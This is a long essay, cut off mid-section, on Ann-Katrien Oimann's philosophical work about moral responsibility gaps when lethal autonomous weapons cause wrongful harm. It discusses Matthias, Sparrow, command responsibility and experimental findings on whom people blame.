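# Ann-Katrien Oimann on responsibility gaps in military AI and autonomous weapons

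## Oimann's work and the argument she starts from

Ann-Katrien Oimann is a Belgian philosopher who studies moral responsibility for the harm that autonomous weapons do. She asks who, if anyone, is responsible when such a weapon causes wrongful harm that no one intended and no one was careless. Suppose a commander sends out a drone that finds and attacks targets on its own, and whose software has kept learning since it left the factory. The engineers tested it properly, and the commander had lawful orders and good reason to trust it. The drone kills a group of farmers whom its software has classified as fighters. It seems that someone should be held responsible for those deaths, but it is hard to say who.

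In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (2023), her survey of the debate, Oimann calls this a hard case. In an easy case, somebody uses the weapon as a tool for a crime. For example, an engineer deliberately programs it to target civilians, or an operator deploys it for an unlawful attack. That person is then responsible, however sophisticated the machine is. In a hard case, there may be no human or machine that meets the conditions for responsibility, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. The line between easy and hard cases depends on what counts as careless. If deploying a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict is itself careless, many hard cases become easy ones.

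### Career and papers

Oimann earned two degrees in philosophy and then a master of laws in intellectual property and ICT law, all at KU Leuven. Her legal studies dealt mainly with privacy and data protection, according to her profile, *Ann-Katrien Oimann*, from Europaeum, a network of European universities. She wrote her doctorate jointly at KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy in Brussels, under Carl Ceulemans, Lode Lauwaert and Stefan Rummens, and received it on 9 January 2025. Belgian Defence funded the research through a project that ran from September 2020 to November 2024. According to the Royal Military Academy, researchers studied whether the new weapons would change how people understand the responsibility that goes with a military role in the ethical half of the project, and whether a weapon's autonomy affects its operator's sense of moral responsibility in the empirical half.

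After the doctorate she worked for the Belgian Ministry of Defence. She is now an assistant professor of AI governance and ethics at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, and she sometimes serves as an expert on AI and defence, including in Belgium's representation to NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. *AI in oorlog*, the Belgian magazine MO*'s announcement of a public lecture in Antwerp in October 2026, also describes her as a reservist. These roles put her closer than most philosophers to the officers whose responsibility is in question. They also mean that an institution with a stake in the answer paid for much of her work.

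Her main writings on the subject are these:

- January 2023: *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, the survey of the debate.
- 2024: *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024), with Fabio Tollon, on whether such gaps are anything new.
- 2024: a paper with Adriana Salatino on whether command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes they should have stopped, suits military AI.
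- January 2025: her doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare* (2025).
- By February 2025: a chapter by Lauwaert and Oimann, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, on whether the gap exists and whether it would matter.

She also co-wrote a paper outside this subject, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, with Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues. Ten months after her doctorate, she gave a talk at the academy, *The Morality of the Use of LAWS* (2025), in which she still presented how responsibility applies to autonomous military systems as a matter of debate.

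### The weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States have not agreed on a definition at the UN talks on conventional weapons, but Oimann finds that most of the definitions in use amount to this one. It excludes remotely piloted drones, because their operators pick the targets. When she wrote her survey, the most discussed possible example of a LAWS was the Kargu-2, a drone that loiters over an area and classifies objects by machine learning. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that it may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to its operator.

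Oimann traces the unease about such weapons to four features. The machine takes over the decision to attack, whereas armies had mostly used autonomy for tasks such as navigation, transport and surveillance. It can search for targets instead of waiting for incoming ones. Its targets are people. It also runs on machine learning, so its behaviour comes from data and experience as well as written rules.

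She argues that none of these features causes much moral concern alone, and that most combinations of two or three have caused little alarm in international discussions. For example, South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can kill people but guards a fixed strip of the demilitarized zone, and Israel's Iron Dome can fire without waiting for a human but targets incoming rockets. A weapon with all four features might have to tell fighters from civilians in a crowded town, sometimes only by how a person behaves. Its makers would need a great deal of accurate data, and they would first have to define what doing the task well means.

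Of the four features, though, machine learning matters most to the argument about responsibility. The other three make a gap more serious, since a gap concerning dead civilians is worse than one concerning a late elevator, but the problem can also arise with unarmed machines. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the paper that first applied the term to autonomous machines, Andreas Matthias used elevators, a Mars rover and a toy dog as examples.

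### Responsible in what sense

Lauwaert and Oimann separate three meanings of "responsible" with a story about a scientist who handles a glass tube of poison in a laboratory. A fly gets into her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she is part of the chain of events that led to the deaths. If she belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, she would also be morally responsible, meaning that it would be justified to blame or punish her, whether or not anybody did. Role responsibility concerns the duties that come with a position, which for her include sealing the room properly and checking the tubes for cracks.

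On their account, only people who helped cause an outcome can be morally responsible for it, though their part can be as indirect as giving an order. People can also be blamed for neglecting the duties of their role.

The responsibility gap concerns moral responsibility. When an autonomous weapon kills people, there may be no one whom it would be right to blame for those particular deaths. This is so even though humans helped cause them by building and deploying the weapon, and engineers and officers keep all their professional duties.

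A missing person in this sense is different from an unidentified one. When someone steps in chewing gum and the culprit is long gone, there is still a person who deserves a reprimand. Lauwaert and Oimann call this an epistemic problem, because we don't know who is to blame. They call the responsibility gap an ontological problem, because there is nobody to blame, even if we know exactly what every engineer and officer did. Better record-keeping can therefore help only with the epistemic problem.

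### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias begins by claiming that it is fair to hold a person responsible only if she had control over her behaviour and its results "in a suitable sense", a phrase he takes from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. He means that she knew the particular facts and could choose freely among alternatives in light of them.

This combines two requirements that Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish. Under the control condition, a person is responsible for what happens only if she can influence it. Under the knowledge condition, she is responsible only if she foresaw the kind of outcome that occurred or should have foreseen it. For example, a driver who causes an accident by running a red light is still to blame if she never learned the rule, because drivers have a duty to know it. Lauwaert and Oimann regard knowledge as one of the classical conditions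 of responsibility, along with causal involvement and the ability to weigh things up and decide. They regard control over events already in motion as an extra condition that Matthias and Sparrow add.

Matthias thinks that with ordinary machines, control passes from the manufacturer to the user. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, in a manual or by common understanding, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for what follows. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

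A machine that keeps learning after delivery does not fit this arrangement, because its maker can no longer specify exactly what it will do. Matthias describes the programmer's loss of control as gradual. In an expert system, she can read the stored rules and correct them. In a neural network, the knowledge is stored in a large matrix of numbers that she cannot interpret, so she has to feed it test cases and infer what it has learned. In reinforcement learning, the system improves by trial and error while already at work, so even the tests become unreliable because the system keeps changing. Errors also become a necessary part of the method rather than defects. In genetic programming, simulated evolution writes the program for her.

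Operators are in no better position. Some of these machines work too fast for a human to supervise, and others have more information than the supervisor does. These advantages are often the reason for using the machines.

Matthias uses the example of a rover to show how there can be no one to hold responsible for an accident. The rover stores images of the terrain it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It then falls into a hole. The operator gave no command to go there. The programmer can reply that the method was appropriate, the code was correct, and the decision rested partly on data the rover collected after landing. Matthias raises the same problem about a learning elevator that strands an executive on the 34th floor, and about a robot dog that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. He thinks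 society cannot do without such machines, so it faces a responsibility gap that traditional ideas of responsibility do not cover.

Two of his own remarks weaken the argument. He accepts that a rover under plain remote control might also fall into a hole through nobody's fault, because of a sandstorm and the long radio delay, and that society absorbs such losses. Blameless accidents can therefore happen without learning machines, so he has to claim that learning machines make them regular and increasingly common. In a footnote he also allows that a manufacturer who failed to advertise the dangers of a learning elevator might be responsible for having sold it. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it could be the main point for weapons, since somebody always decides to use them.

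### Sparrow on robot war crimes

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war and added a premise about just war. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when the machine does it.

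Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He bases this on respect for the enemy. If nobody answers for the decision to kill people, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are also entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds a practical reason, which is that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifiable culprits. He accepts that there will be occasional accidents in which no one is to blame, but he objects to weapons for which that is the typical result.

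He then considers the programmers. They are responsible if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they told the buyers that the system might attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle take on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

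The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for responsibility. Artillery shells sometimes land off target, and the officer who ordered the fire is responsible for the people they kill, because he accepted the risk. Sparrow concedes that this comparison may be close enough for a weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that it is somewhat unpredictable. He rejects it for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence what the machine does but don't determine it, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish him for its decisions.

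Sparrow argues that a being can be morally responsible only if it can be punished, and that punishment requires suffering. Docking a robot's wages, restraining it or destroying it would not be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot that met this standard would be a moral person, and its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending robots. Lauwaert and Oimann also hold that today's machines cannot be responsible, because blame cannot affect them, but they leave open whether machines in the distant future could be.

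Sparrow compares autonomous weapons most closely to child soldiers. A child soldier makes decisions that the officer who sent him does not control, but the child understands too little of what he is doing to deserve punishment. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army can blame the officer, which risks a grave injustice to him, or blame nobody, which wrongs the people the weapon kills. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Requiring a human to approve every shot would avoid the dilemma for a while, but he thinks the speed of combat and weak communication links will push armies to drop the requirement.

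Philosophers usually cite Matthias and Sparrow together, as Oimann does, but the two arguments make different assumptions about the machine. Matthias's requires only that nobody can adequately predict or control it, while Sparrow's requires that it choose in some stronger sense. Sparrow admits that what it means to say such a machine "could" attack the wrong target remains "somewhat mysterious". The drone that kills farmers because its software misclassified them fits Matthias's description well but Sparrow's rather badly, because the case need not involve anything more than unpredictability and, by Sparrow's own comparison with artillery, the drone's commander may be responsible.

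## Why philosophers disagree about whether the gap exists

Philosophers have argued about Matthias's and Sparrow's conclusion for two decades without settling it. In her survey, Oimann sorts their arguments by three questions: whether responsibility gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. A philosopher can answer yes to one question and no to another. Patrick Taylor Smith, for example, accepts that LAWS may kill people without anyone being accountable, but denies that this is new, because human soldiers also do things their commanders neither ordered nor expected. Others accept that the gap exists and propose to close it by tracing causes, by changing liability rules, by holding the machine itself responsible, or by treating the humans and the machine as collaborators.

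Oimann gives three reasons why philosophers disagree about whether the responsibility gap exists. They mean different things when they ask who is responsible, they confuse the gap with the problem of many hands, and they disagree about whether a lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is more like a tool or a soldier.

### Responsible for what

People can be responsible for designing a weapon, producing it, spreading it to other countries or deploying it. Oimann says that those who believe in the gap make a narrower claim, that it is impossible to hold individual users, including commanders, operators and political authorities, morally responsible after the event for a particular outcome. In this sense, a gap can remain even if the state pays compensation.

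Oimann uses the narrow sense against two groups of critics. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that we can always hold people responsible if they risked harm or made some minimal causal contribution to it. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini, as she reads them, place responsibility on computer scientists, engineers and organisations because of their forward-looking duties. Oimann replies that responsibility for design cannot replace responsibility for use. A manufacturer is responsible for a rifle's safety, but the soldier is still responsible for firing it. The critics would have to explain how an engineer could be to blame for the deaths of the farmers in the drone case, and not just for poor engineering.

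Oimann adds that lethal autonomous weapon systems make the roles of developers and users harder to tell apart. Engineers now make some targeting decisions that only users once made, and commanders may one day adjust the weapon's settings in the field. Developers could therefore be responsible for how the weapon is used as well as for its design, but she thinks the critics have not shown how.

Her description of Marino and Tamburrini is not quite right. In *Learning robots and human responsibility* (2006), they discuss damage that has already happened, and they allow that nobody may be morally responsible for it. They turn from moral responsibility to liability. The law already makes parents pay for some of the damage their children do, and makes producers pay for harm to consumers because they profit from the product. The forward-looking duties in their paper mostly concern who should help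 write such rules for robots. So they don't really deny the gap in Oimann's sense. Elsewhere in the survey, she makes the better objection that deciding who pays compensation doesn't settle who deserves blame.

The definition resolves most of the disagreement with Marino and Tamburrini, because the two sides were talking about different things. It resolves much less of the disagreement with Köhler, Roughley and Sauer. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it may kill civilians is a user, and he has risked harm. If that is enough to make him blameworthy for the deaths, there is no gap even in the narrow sense. Oimann would need an argument beyond the definition to show that it is not enough.

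The restriction to users is also awkward. Matthias and Sparrow both argued that programmers are not responsible, which would have been unnecessary if only users counted. Oimann writes in her introduction that there is a gap if no human involved can or should be held responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann say that finding one responsible person is enough to refute the claim that there is a gap. This wider definition fits the moral concern better. If a programmer were responsible for the farmers' deaths, the farmers' relatives would have someone to blame, even if he was not a user.

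### Many hands

The problem of many hands arises when many people contribute to a harm and it is unclear how to allocate responsibility among them. Many people help to build and deploy a LAWS, and some authors conclude that their number causes the responsibility gap or makes it worse. Oimann disagrees, arguing that one person's responsibility does not shrink when others join in, because there is no fixed amount of responsibility to divide among them. If three people push a man off a bridge, each is to blame for his death, and a fourth helper would not make the others less guilty. On this view, a gap arises only if each person fails to meet the conditions for responsibility, which could happen even if only one engineer and one officer were involved.

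Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under the leading theories and how much seems warranted by our robust intuitions, so a gap can be partial. Suppose that the only person at fault for the farmers' deaths is an engineer who made a trivial oversight. On Da Silva's definition there may still be a gap, because so little blame seems out of proportion to the deaths. On a definition that requires nobody to be responsible, there is no gap, because the engineer is responsible. Oimann's point about fixed amounts does not rule out partial gaps, since blame can come in degrees without adding up to a set total.

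She has also given two accounts of the problem of many hands. In the survey she says that it is essentially normative. Even if we knew exactly what every member of an organisation had done, we might find that the organisation was responsible but that it would be unfair to blame any of its members. This differs from a responsibility gap because the group is still responsible.

In their chapter, Lauwaert and Oimann call it an epistemic problem instead. Their example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and someone else had failed to check them. The ship was already unstable, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were to blame, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what, and to what extent.

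More information would help with the ferry, because individuals had done wrong, but not with the organisation in the survey. Whether that second case differs from a responsibility gap depends on whether groups can be morally responsible. Oimann notes that philosophers disagree about this and does not take a side. If groups cannot be responsible, nobody is responsible in her many-hands case, so it is a responsibility gap too. If they can be, perhaps an army is responsible for what its autonomous weapons do, and there is a gap only because the narrow sense is limited to individuals.

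### Tools or soldiers

People who deny the gap often compare LAWS to ordinary weapons. They argue that a machine's "decision" is only a delayed human decision. The lawyer Marco Sassòli holds that weapons are objects, which makes them different in kind from human subjects, and that no weapon falls in between. He and Patrick Nagler conclude that we should treat civilian deaths from LAWS like those from any conventional weapon.

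People who believe in the gap tend to compare LAWS to soldiers. A commander can give a soldier a goal and leave him to judge how to reach it. LAWS similarly pursue goals without fixed rules for reaching them, so David Gunkel and others argue that such technology replaces the user and not just the user's tools.

Oimann thinks LAWS are more than tools but not moral agents. She says they may be closer to soldiers than people assume, partly because some human soldiers decide so little. As evidence, she cites Merel Ekelhof's study of how an air force uses a crewed F-16 to attack a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other personnel plan the mission in detail and validate the target before takeoff. The pilot flies to an area from which the bomb can reach the target, enters the coordinates and presses the release switch at a moment suggested by a computer, and need not see the target. But Oimann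 doesn't consider LAWS moral agents, because their original programming and hardware still limit what they can decide.

The F-16 case shows that a pilot may have little say over an attack. People on the ground still had much say in that case because they chose and checked the target, whereas with a LAWS the software makes that choice. Defenders of the tool view could use the same example to argue that responsibility in air operations has long rested mainly with planners and commanders.

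The comparison with soldiers doesn't create a gap by itself either, because we can blame a soldier who uses his discretion to commit a crime. A gap becomes plausible only if LAWS have discretion, as soldiers do, but it makes no more sense to blame them than to blame a tool. Oimann's middle position combines these two features, but she doesn't say how much discretion a machine must have before its commander is no longer responsible.

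### Opening the black box

Some authors think that responsibility is hard to assign mainly because nobody can see why a learning system did what it did. They argue that the gap would disappear if engineers could open this "black box" and identify every link between cause and effect. Dan Saxon goes further and suggests that the recording systems on autonomous drones may make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility.

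Oimann objects that this confuses moral responsibility with causation. A complete record can at best show who helped cause a death, not whether any of them deserves blame. She also argues that a weaker causal link need not mean less responsibility. When an officer gives subordinates some latitude, his order is less directly connected to the result, but moral responsibility still passes up the chain of command. Tracing the causal link therefore won't close the gap if a weak link isn't what creates it.

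Her objection succeeds against people who expect records alone to settle the question. Records could still show whether a case was a hard one. For example, a log might show that testers had warned the commander that the software mistook farm tools for rifles. He would then have known the risk, and deploying the weapon near farms would look careless. Transparency before deployment could do more, because the commander could learn of the risk in time to act on it.

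### Being responsible and holding responsible

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon instead think the debate has stalled because it repeats an older dispute about responsibility itself. Philosophers used to assume that a person's capacities, such as free will, determine whether she is responsible, and that this in turn determines whether others may blame her. Many philosophers read P. F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) as reversing this order. On this reading, people are responsible because of our practice of holding one another responsible, which includes reactions such as resentment.

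Suppose most people began to blame small children as if they were adults. If being responsible comes first, they are mistaken because children lack the necessary capacities. If holding responsible comes first, their mistake is harder to explain, since the explanation cannot simply appeal to capacities. The usual answer is that blame also has to be fitting. For example, someone who mistakes a piece of wood in the water for a snake is understandably afraid, but the fear isn't fitting because there is no snake.

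Oimann and Tollon then sort seven authors by their wording. If an author grounds responsibility in capacities, with terms such as "autonomy" or "control", they conclude that being responsible comes first for that author. If an author grounds it in changing social practices, they conclude that holding responsible comes first. This is the result:

| | There is a gap | There is no gap |
|---|---|---|
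| **Being responsible comes first** | Robert Sparrow, Heather Roff | John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld, Johannes Himmelreich |
| **Holding responsible comes first** | No one | Daniel Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

Roff, like Sparrow, argues that the machines lack the kind of autonomy morality requires and that the humans lack control. Himmelreich also thinks responsibility requires control, but he thinks a commander who cannot control a particular harm can still control the risk of it. Tigard thinks our practices of blame are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Coeckelbergh stresses that we are responsible *to* other people, and he ties control and knowledge to how a situation appears to those involved.

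Oimann and Tollon think the empty position is highly improbable, because people usually describe the gap as a failure to meet the conditions for being responsible, and those who see our practices as adaptable tend to regard it as a practical challenge. But it is easy to imagine someone holding this position on the grounds that people are responsible only if resentment towards them is fitting, and that when a LAWS kills farmers, there is a great deal of resentment but it isn't fitting towards anyone.

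Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, a desire to punish that finds no suitable target, comes close to this, but his place in the table is doubtful. Oimann and Tollon put him in the top row mainly because he writes that blame usually depends on whether an agent has the right capacities. They count him as a sceptic because the desire to punish could persist even if someone bridged the responsibility gap. That would show that the two gaps are distinct, not that he denies either. They also call the retribution gap a more specific case of a responsibility gap, which implies that anyone who believes in a retribution gap also believes in a responsibility gap. Oimann notes in her survey that Danaher argued in 2022 that we sometimes have reason to welcome responsibility gaps, which would make little sense if there weren't any.

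Sorting authors by their wording is generally unreliable. Oimann and Tollon acknowledge that theories on which holding someone responsible comes first also use concepts such as control, but ultimately ground them differently. An author's use of the word "control" therefore reveals little about which kind of theory they hold. Oimann and Tollon also admit that there could be other explanations of what these authors say, and they only hope that seven authors are a representative enough sample.

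Even if the table is correct, it explains only part of the disagreement. Five of the seven authors agree that being responsible comes first, yet they disagree about the gap. Sparrow and Himmelreich differ over whether control of a risk is enough, and the dispute about Strawson doesn't settle that question. That dispute does help explain why Sparrow and Roff have so little exchange with Tigard and Coeckelbergh, since the first pair looks for missing capacities and the second for ways to adapt our practices.

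Oimann and Tollon also recommend studying concrete cases, because most of the literature discusses weapons and cars without saying what a particular system can do. This would help with the dispute between Sparrow and Himmelreich, since a commander's control over a risk depends on factors such as how reliable the weapon is and where he sends it.

### Nobody to blame, or nobody we can identify

Oimann and Tollon say they are agnostic about whether responsibility gaps exist and whether anyone can solve them. But like Lauwaert and Oimann, they regard a gap as an ontological problem, and they criticise authors who treat it as an epistemic one.

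In their conclusion, however, they say that a proposal by Peter Königs might hold promise. He suggests that the debate is about how to determine a person's level of responsibility, not about whether anyone is responsible. They like his attempt to move beyond metaphysical disputes. But if he is right, the gap is an epistemic problem after all. One could reply that they are criticizing people who think tracing causes would solve everything, whereas Königs is concerned with degrees of blame, which a list of causes might not reveal. That reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it, because uncertainty about how responsible someone is differs from nobody being responsible.

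*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further in Königs's direction. It proposes replacing the concept with two others: "epistemic responsibility gaps", where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and "control misalignments", where the problem is how control is arranged. This would separate two issues that are often conflated in the debate, but it would also abandon the term's traditional meaning.

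*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) divides the literature into four camps. Pessimists think the gap is real and hard to bridge, solutionists think we can bridge it, and trivialisers doubt that it is a genuine concern. Differentialists add distinctions or comment on the debate itself. Königs is classed as a trivialiser, and Oimann and Danaher as differentialists, a label that suits Danaher better than "sceptic". Tigard is in two camps, because he denies the gap in one paper and defends holding machines responsible in another. The scheme is simpler than Oimann's, but it combines questions that she separates, such as whether the gap exists and whether it matters.

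Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke complain that differentialists offer no solution and may make one harder to find. They propose that a machine has no right to act freely, so its user lends it his own right and is responsible for what it does. This does not answer Sparrow's question of whether it is fair to punish the user for decisions he did not control, and answering it requires some of the distinctions that Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke find unhelpful.

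Oimann is cautious about whether the gap exists. In the survey, she concludes only that if there is a gap in the narrow sense, it is not easy to close. She takes a clearer position in the chapter with Lauwaert, where they argue that a lack of control does not by itself create a gap, but that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. In the chapter's summary, they write more bluntly that autonomous AI does not cause a responsibility gap. In the abstract of her November 2025 talk, Oimann promised to map the main positions and clarify what is at stake, but did not say whether she thinks the gap exists.

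## Whether commanders can be held responsible for what the weapon does

The most obvious person to blame for the farmers' deaths is the commander who sent the drone. He didn't kill them or order anyone to, but under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are criminally liable if they had actual control over a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the subordinate's crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Versions of this rule appear in the statute of the International Criminal Court and in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to Oimann, most courts treat it as liability for an omission connected with the subordinate's crime, not as a separate offence.

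Command responsibility appeals to people who want to close the responsibility gap, because more direct forms of liability seem to fail. To convict the drone's commander directly, a prosecutor would have to show intent or recklessness and a direct causal link to the deaths. Under command responsibility, it may be enough to show that he supervised badly.

### Supervising a machine

The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues similarly about moral responsibility in a 2018 paper that Oimann quotes. He says military robots collaborate with the humans who have authority over them rather than acting independently. He compares the robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches. Humans start the operation, and they would change the software or stop using the robot if it behaved badly. He concludes that these humans bear significant responsibility, even if the robot does most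 of the work.

Oimann agrees that commanders still decide where, when and against whom to use force, and that they choose to hand over some of their control. But she thinks Nyholm's solution takes too little account of machine learning. A LAWS's behavior depends on its target-selection code, a chaotic environment and the enemy's unpredictable actions, so in practice the commander cannot predict it. Unlike an officer who trains soldiers, the commander also didn't train the weapon, and other people largely determine how it behaves. At worst, she writes, he may be blamed unfairly, merely for his position in the chain of command.

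The objection about training is the weakest of these. Officers often lead soldiers someone else trained, and they can still be to blame for giving a task to a unit they know is unreliable. A commander could similarly learn from test reports that a weapon is unreliable. The objection about prediction is stronger, and it also applies to Nyholm's comparison. A parent can stop a child who is about to pull up the wrong plant, but a commander may have no link to the drone when it attacks, and changing its software afterwards doesn't help the farmers.

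Oimann also mentions a legal difficulty that Thompson Chengeta and others have raised. Command responsibility depends on a subordinate's wrongdoing, and a machine that cannot act consciously cannot commit a crime. The doctrine would therefore have to change before it could apply to LAWS.

### Responsibility without control

In their chapter, Lauwaert and Oimann argue instead that a person can be morally responsible for events that she started but can no longer control. Lauwaert had already rejected control as a necessary condition for responsibility in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility* (2021), an article on Sparrow that the chapter partly draws on. This may help explain why Lauwaert and Oimann are more willing to blame commanders in the chapter than Oimann is in her survey.

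Lauwaert and Oimann's first example is an army officer who arms a child soldier, who then kills civilians. They expect most people to blame the officer, although he didn't control what the child did. Sparrow used child soldiers to support the opposite conclusion, that blaming the officer risks a grave injustice. Lauwaert and Oimann's judgment seems more natural, but people may be blaming the officer for arming a child rather than for the killings. Arming a child is already a serious wrong, whereas deploying a weapon may be lawful and sensible.

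Their second example partly avoids this difficulty. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she chose to drive knowing that she might have one and that it could cause an accident. The printed text says that "perhaps few, if any" people would hold her responsible. This must be a slip, because the argument needs the opposite, the next sentences explain why she is responsible, and the authors later say outright that she is.

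They then apply the same reasoning to the commander. He knows that autonomous weapons can kill civilians, or he should know, because his role requires him to consider what might go wrong. He can weigh that danger against the advantages, such as fewer deaths among his own troops. If he then deploys the weapon, he accepts the risk, and punishing him is justified if the weapon kills civilians.

This shows that losing control doesn't automatically excuse anyone, but not that everyone who knowingly takes a risk is to blame for the result. Every motorist knows that a child might run into the road, but we don't usually blame a careful driver who hits one. We blame the driver with epilepsy if her risk of a seizure was too high to justify the trip. If the commander's risk was also unjustifiable, he was careless, and it was never hard to explain why he is to blame. If it was justified, the comparison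 with the driver gives little reason to blame him. Lauwaert and Oimann could reply that being responsible only makes someone a candidate for punishment, which need not follow, but the careful motorist doesn't seem to be even a candidate.

The chapter also gives an example in which technology reduces responsibility without removing it. A soldier who shoots a terror suspect with a working pistol is fully or almost fully responsible for the death. Another soldier checks the result of a semi-automatic drone's search and orders it to fire, but a manufacturing defect has led the drone to the wrong person. Lauwaert and Oimann say most people would consider the second soldier less responsible. They deny that handing over every decision would reduce responsibility to nothing, but they don't say how much would remain. That amount could matter on Da Silva's definition, which allows partial gaps.

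### What the commander has to foresee

Oimann's survey and the chapter seem to conflict on what a commander must know to be held responsible. In the main text of the survey, Oimann writes that it is fair to hold a commander responsible only if he knew, or ought to have known, that an action would cause "a particular bad outcome". In the chapter, it is enough that he could foresee the kind of accident that occurred, even if he could not know whether, when or where it would happen.

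The survey is inconsistent on this point. A footnote to the same sentence requires that a person be able to foresee "a certain kind of outcome", and a note in the chapter uses the same words. This requirement is better, because if a commander had to foresee the particular deaths, an officer who orders artillery fire would rarely be responsible for a stray shell. If foreseeing the kind of outcome is enough, the fact that nobody can predict the drone's next move does not excuse its commander.

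It also matters how specific the kind is. Almost any weapon may kill civilians, so knowing this does little to help a commander decide whether to use a particular one. If he knows that the software sometimes mistakes farm tools for rifles, he has a reason to keep the drone away from farms. The driver with epilepsy has this more specific knowledge, because she knows about a particular danger that most drivers don't pose. Lauwaert and Oimann attribute only the general knowledge to the commander when they say that killing civilians and destroying their homes are foreseeable results of using LAWS.

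They accept that unforeseeable harm may still leave a responsibility gap, but they give no example, and they describe what is foreseeable so broadly that few, if any, cases would qualify. Many could qualify under a narrower description, such as a drone failing in a way no test had revealed.

A commander may also prefer not to know the risks his weapon poses to civilians. In *I Plead Ignorance* (2026), Jonathan Kwik argues that the unpredictable and unintuitive behaviour of modern AI gives users of autonomous weapons more opportunities to remain ignorant of these risks, even after a first incident in which civilians died. Kwik models how a user's state of mind changes after he learns of the incident and decides whether to pursue an inquiry. An inquiry might give him the knowledge that would make him criminally liable next time, so he has an incentive to neglect his duties to monitor the weapon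 and carry out post-battle analysis. Morally, the "should have known" standard covers this commander, because he had a duty to look. But the standard won't deter commanders if courts cannot establish what an inquiry would have found, and Oimann's survey warns that it would be very hard to prove how much a commander should have known.

### Whom people blame

Oimann and Salatino (2025, *AI and Ethics* 5:1757–1767; online 2024) compare the doctrine of command responsibility with psychological evidence. Salatino, from the Royal Military Academy's life sciences department, has studied the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects.

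They begin with three findings that make it seem plausible to extend the doctrine to machines. First, people readily treat robots as subordinates. American soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their PackBot robots names and battlefield promotions, and mourned those that were destroyed. Second, people blame a commander at least as much for sending a machine as for sending a human. Third, in an experiment by Salatino and others, working with an autonomous system didn't seem to weaken people's sense of agency when making moral decisions.

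The second finding comes from Kneer and Christen's *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023), a draft of a study that *Science and Engineering Ethics* published in 2024. They adapted Sparrow's example for an online survey. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, but the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot was an experienced human in half of the story's versions and an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions" in the other half. Each participant read one version and rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility from 1 to 7. Of the 398 people recruited, 307 remained after checks for attention and native language.

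The table gives the differences between the two versions in standard deviations. All of them are statistically significant.

| | US | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| How much more responsible the general was with an AI pilot | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Oimann and Salatino report that Japanese participants considered the general equally responsible in both versions. In the draft, however, Japanese participants blamed him significantly more when the pilot was a machine, as Americans and Germans did. Unlike the other two groups, they rated him clearly above the scale's midpoint in both versions.

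Participants also blamed the machine, giving it an average rating above the midpoint overall, although Sparrow had expected people to resist blaming a machine. They held the general who sent the machine less responsible than the human pilot in the other version. Kneer and Christen conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems, but this is right only if the comparison is with the human pilot. Participants blamed a general who sent a machine more than one who sent a human.

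The study concerns a machine that deliberately commits a war crime, so it doesn't show whom people would blame if a drone mistook farmers for fighters.

### How responsible commanders feel

Oimann and Salatino then cite evidence that seems less favourable to the doctrine. They take experiments by Emilie Caspar and others to show that both the person who gives an order and the person who carries it out feel less responsible than someone who acts alone.

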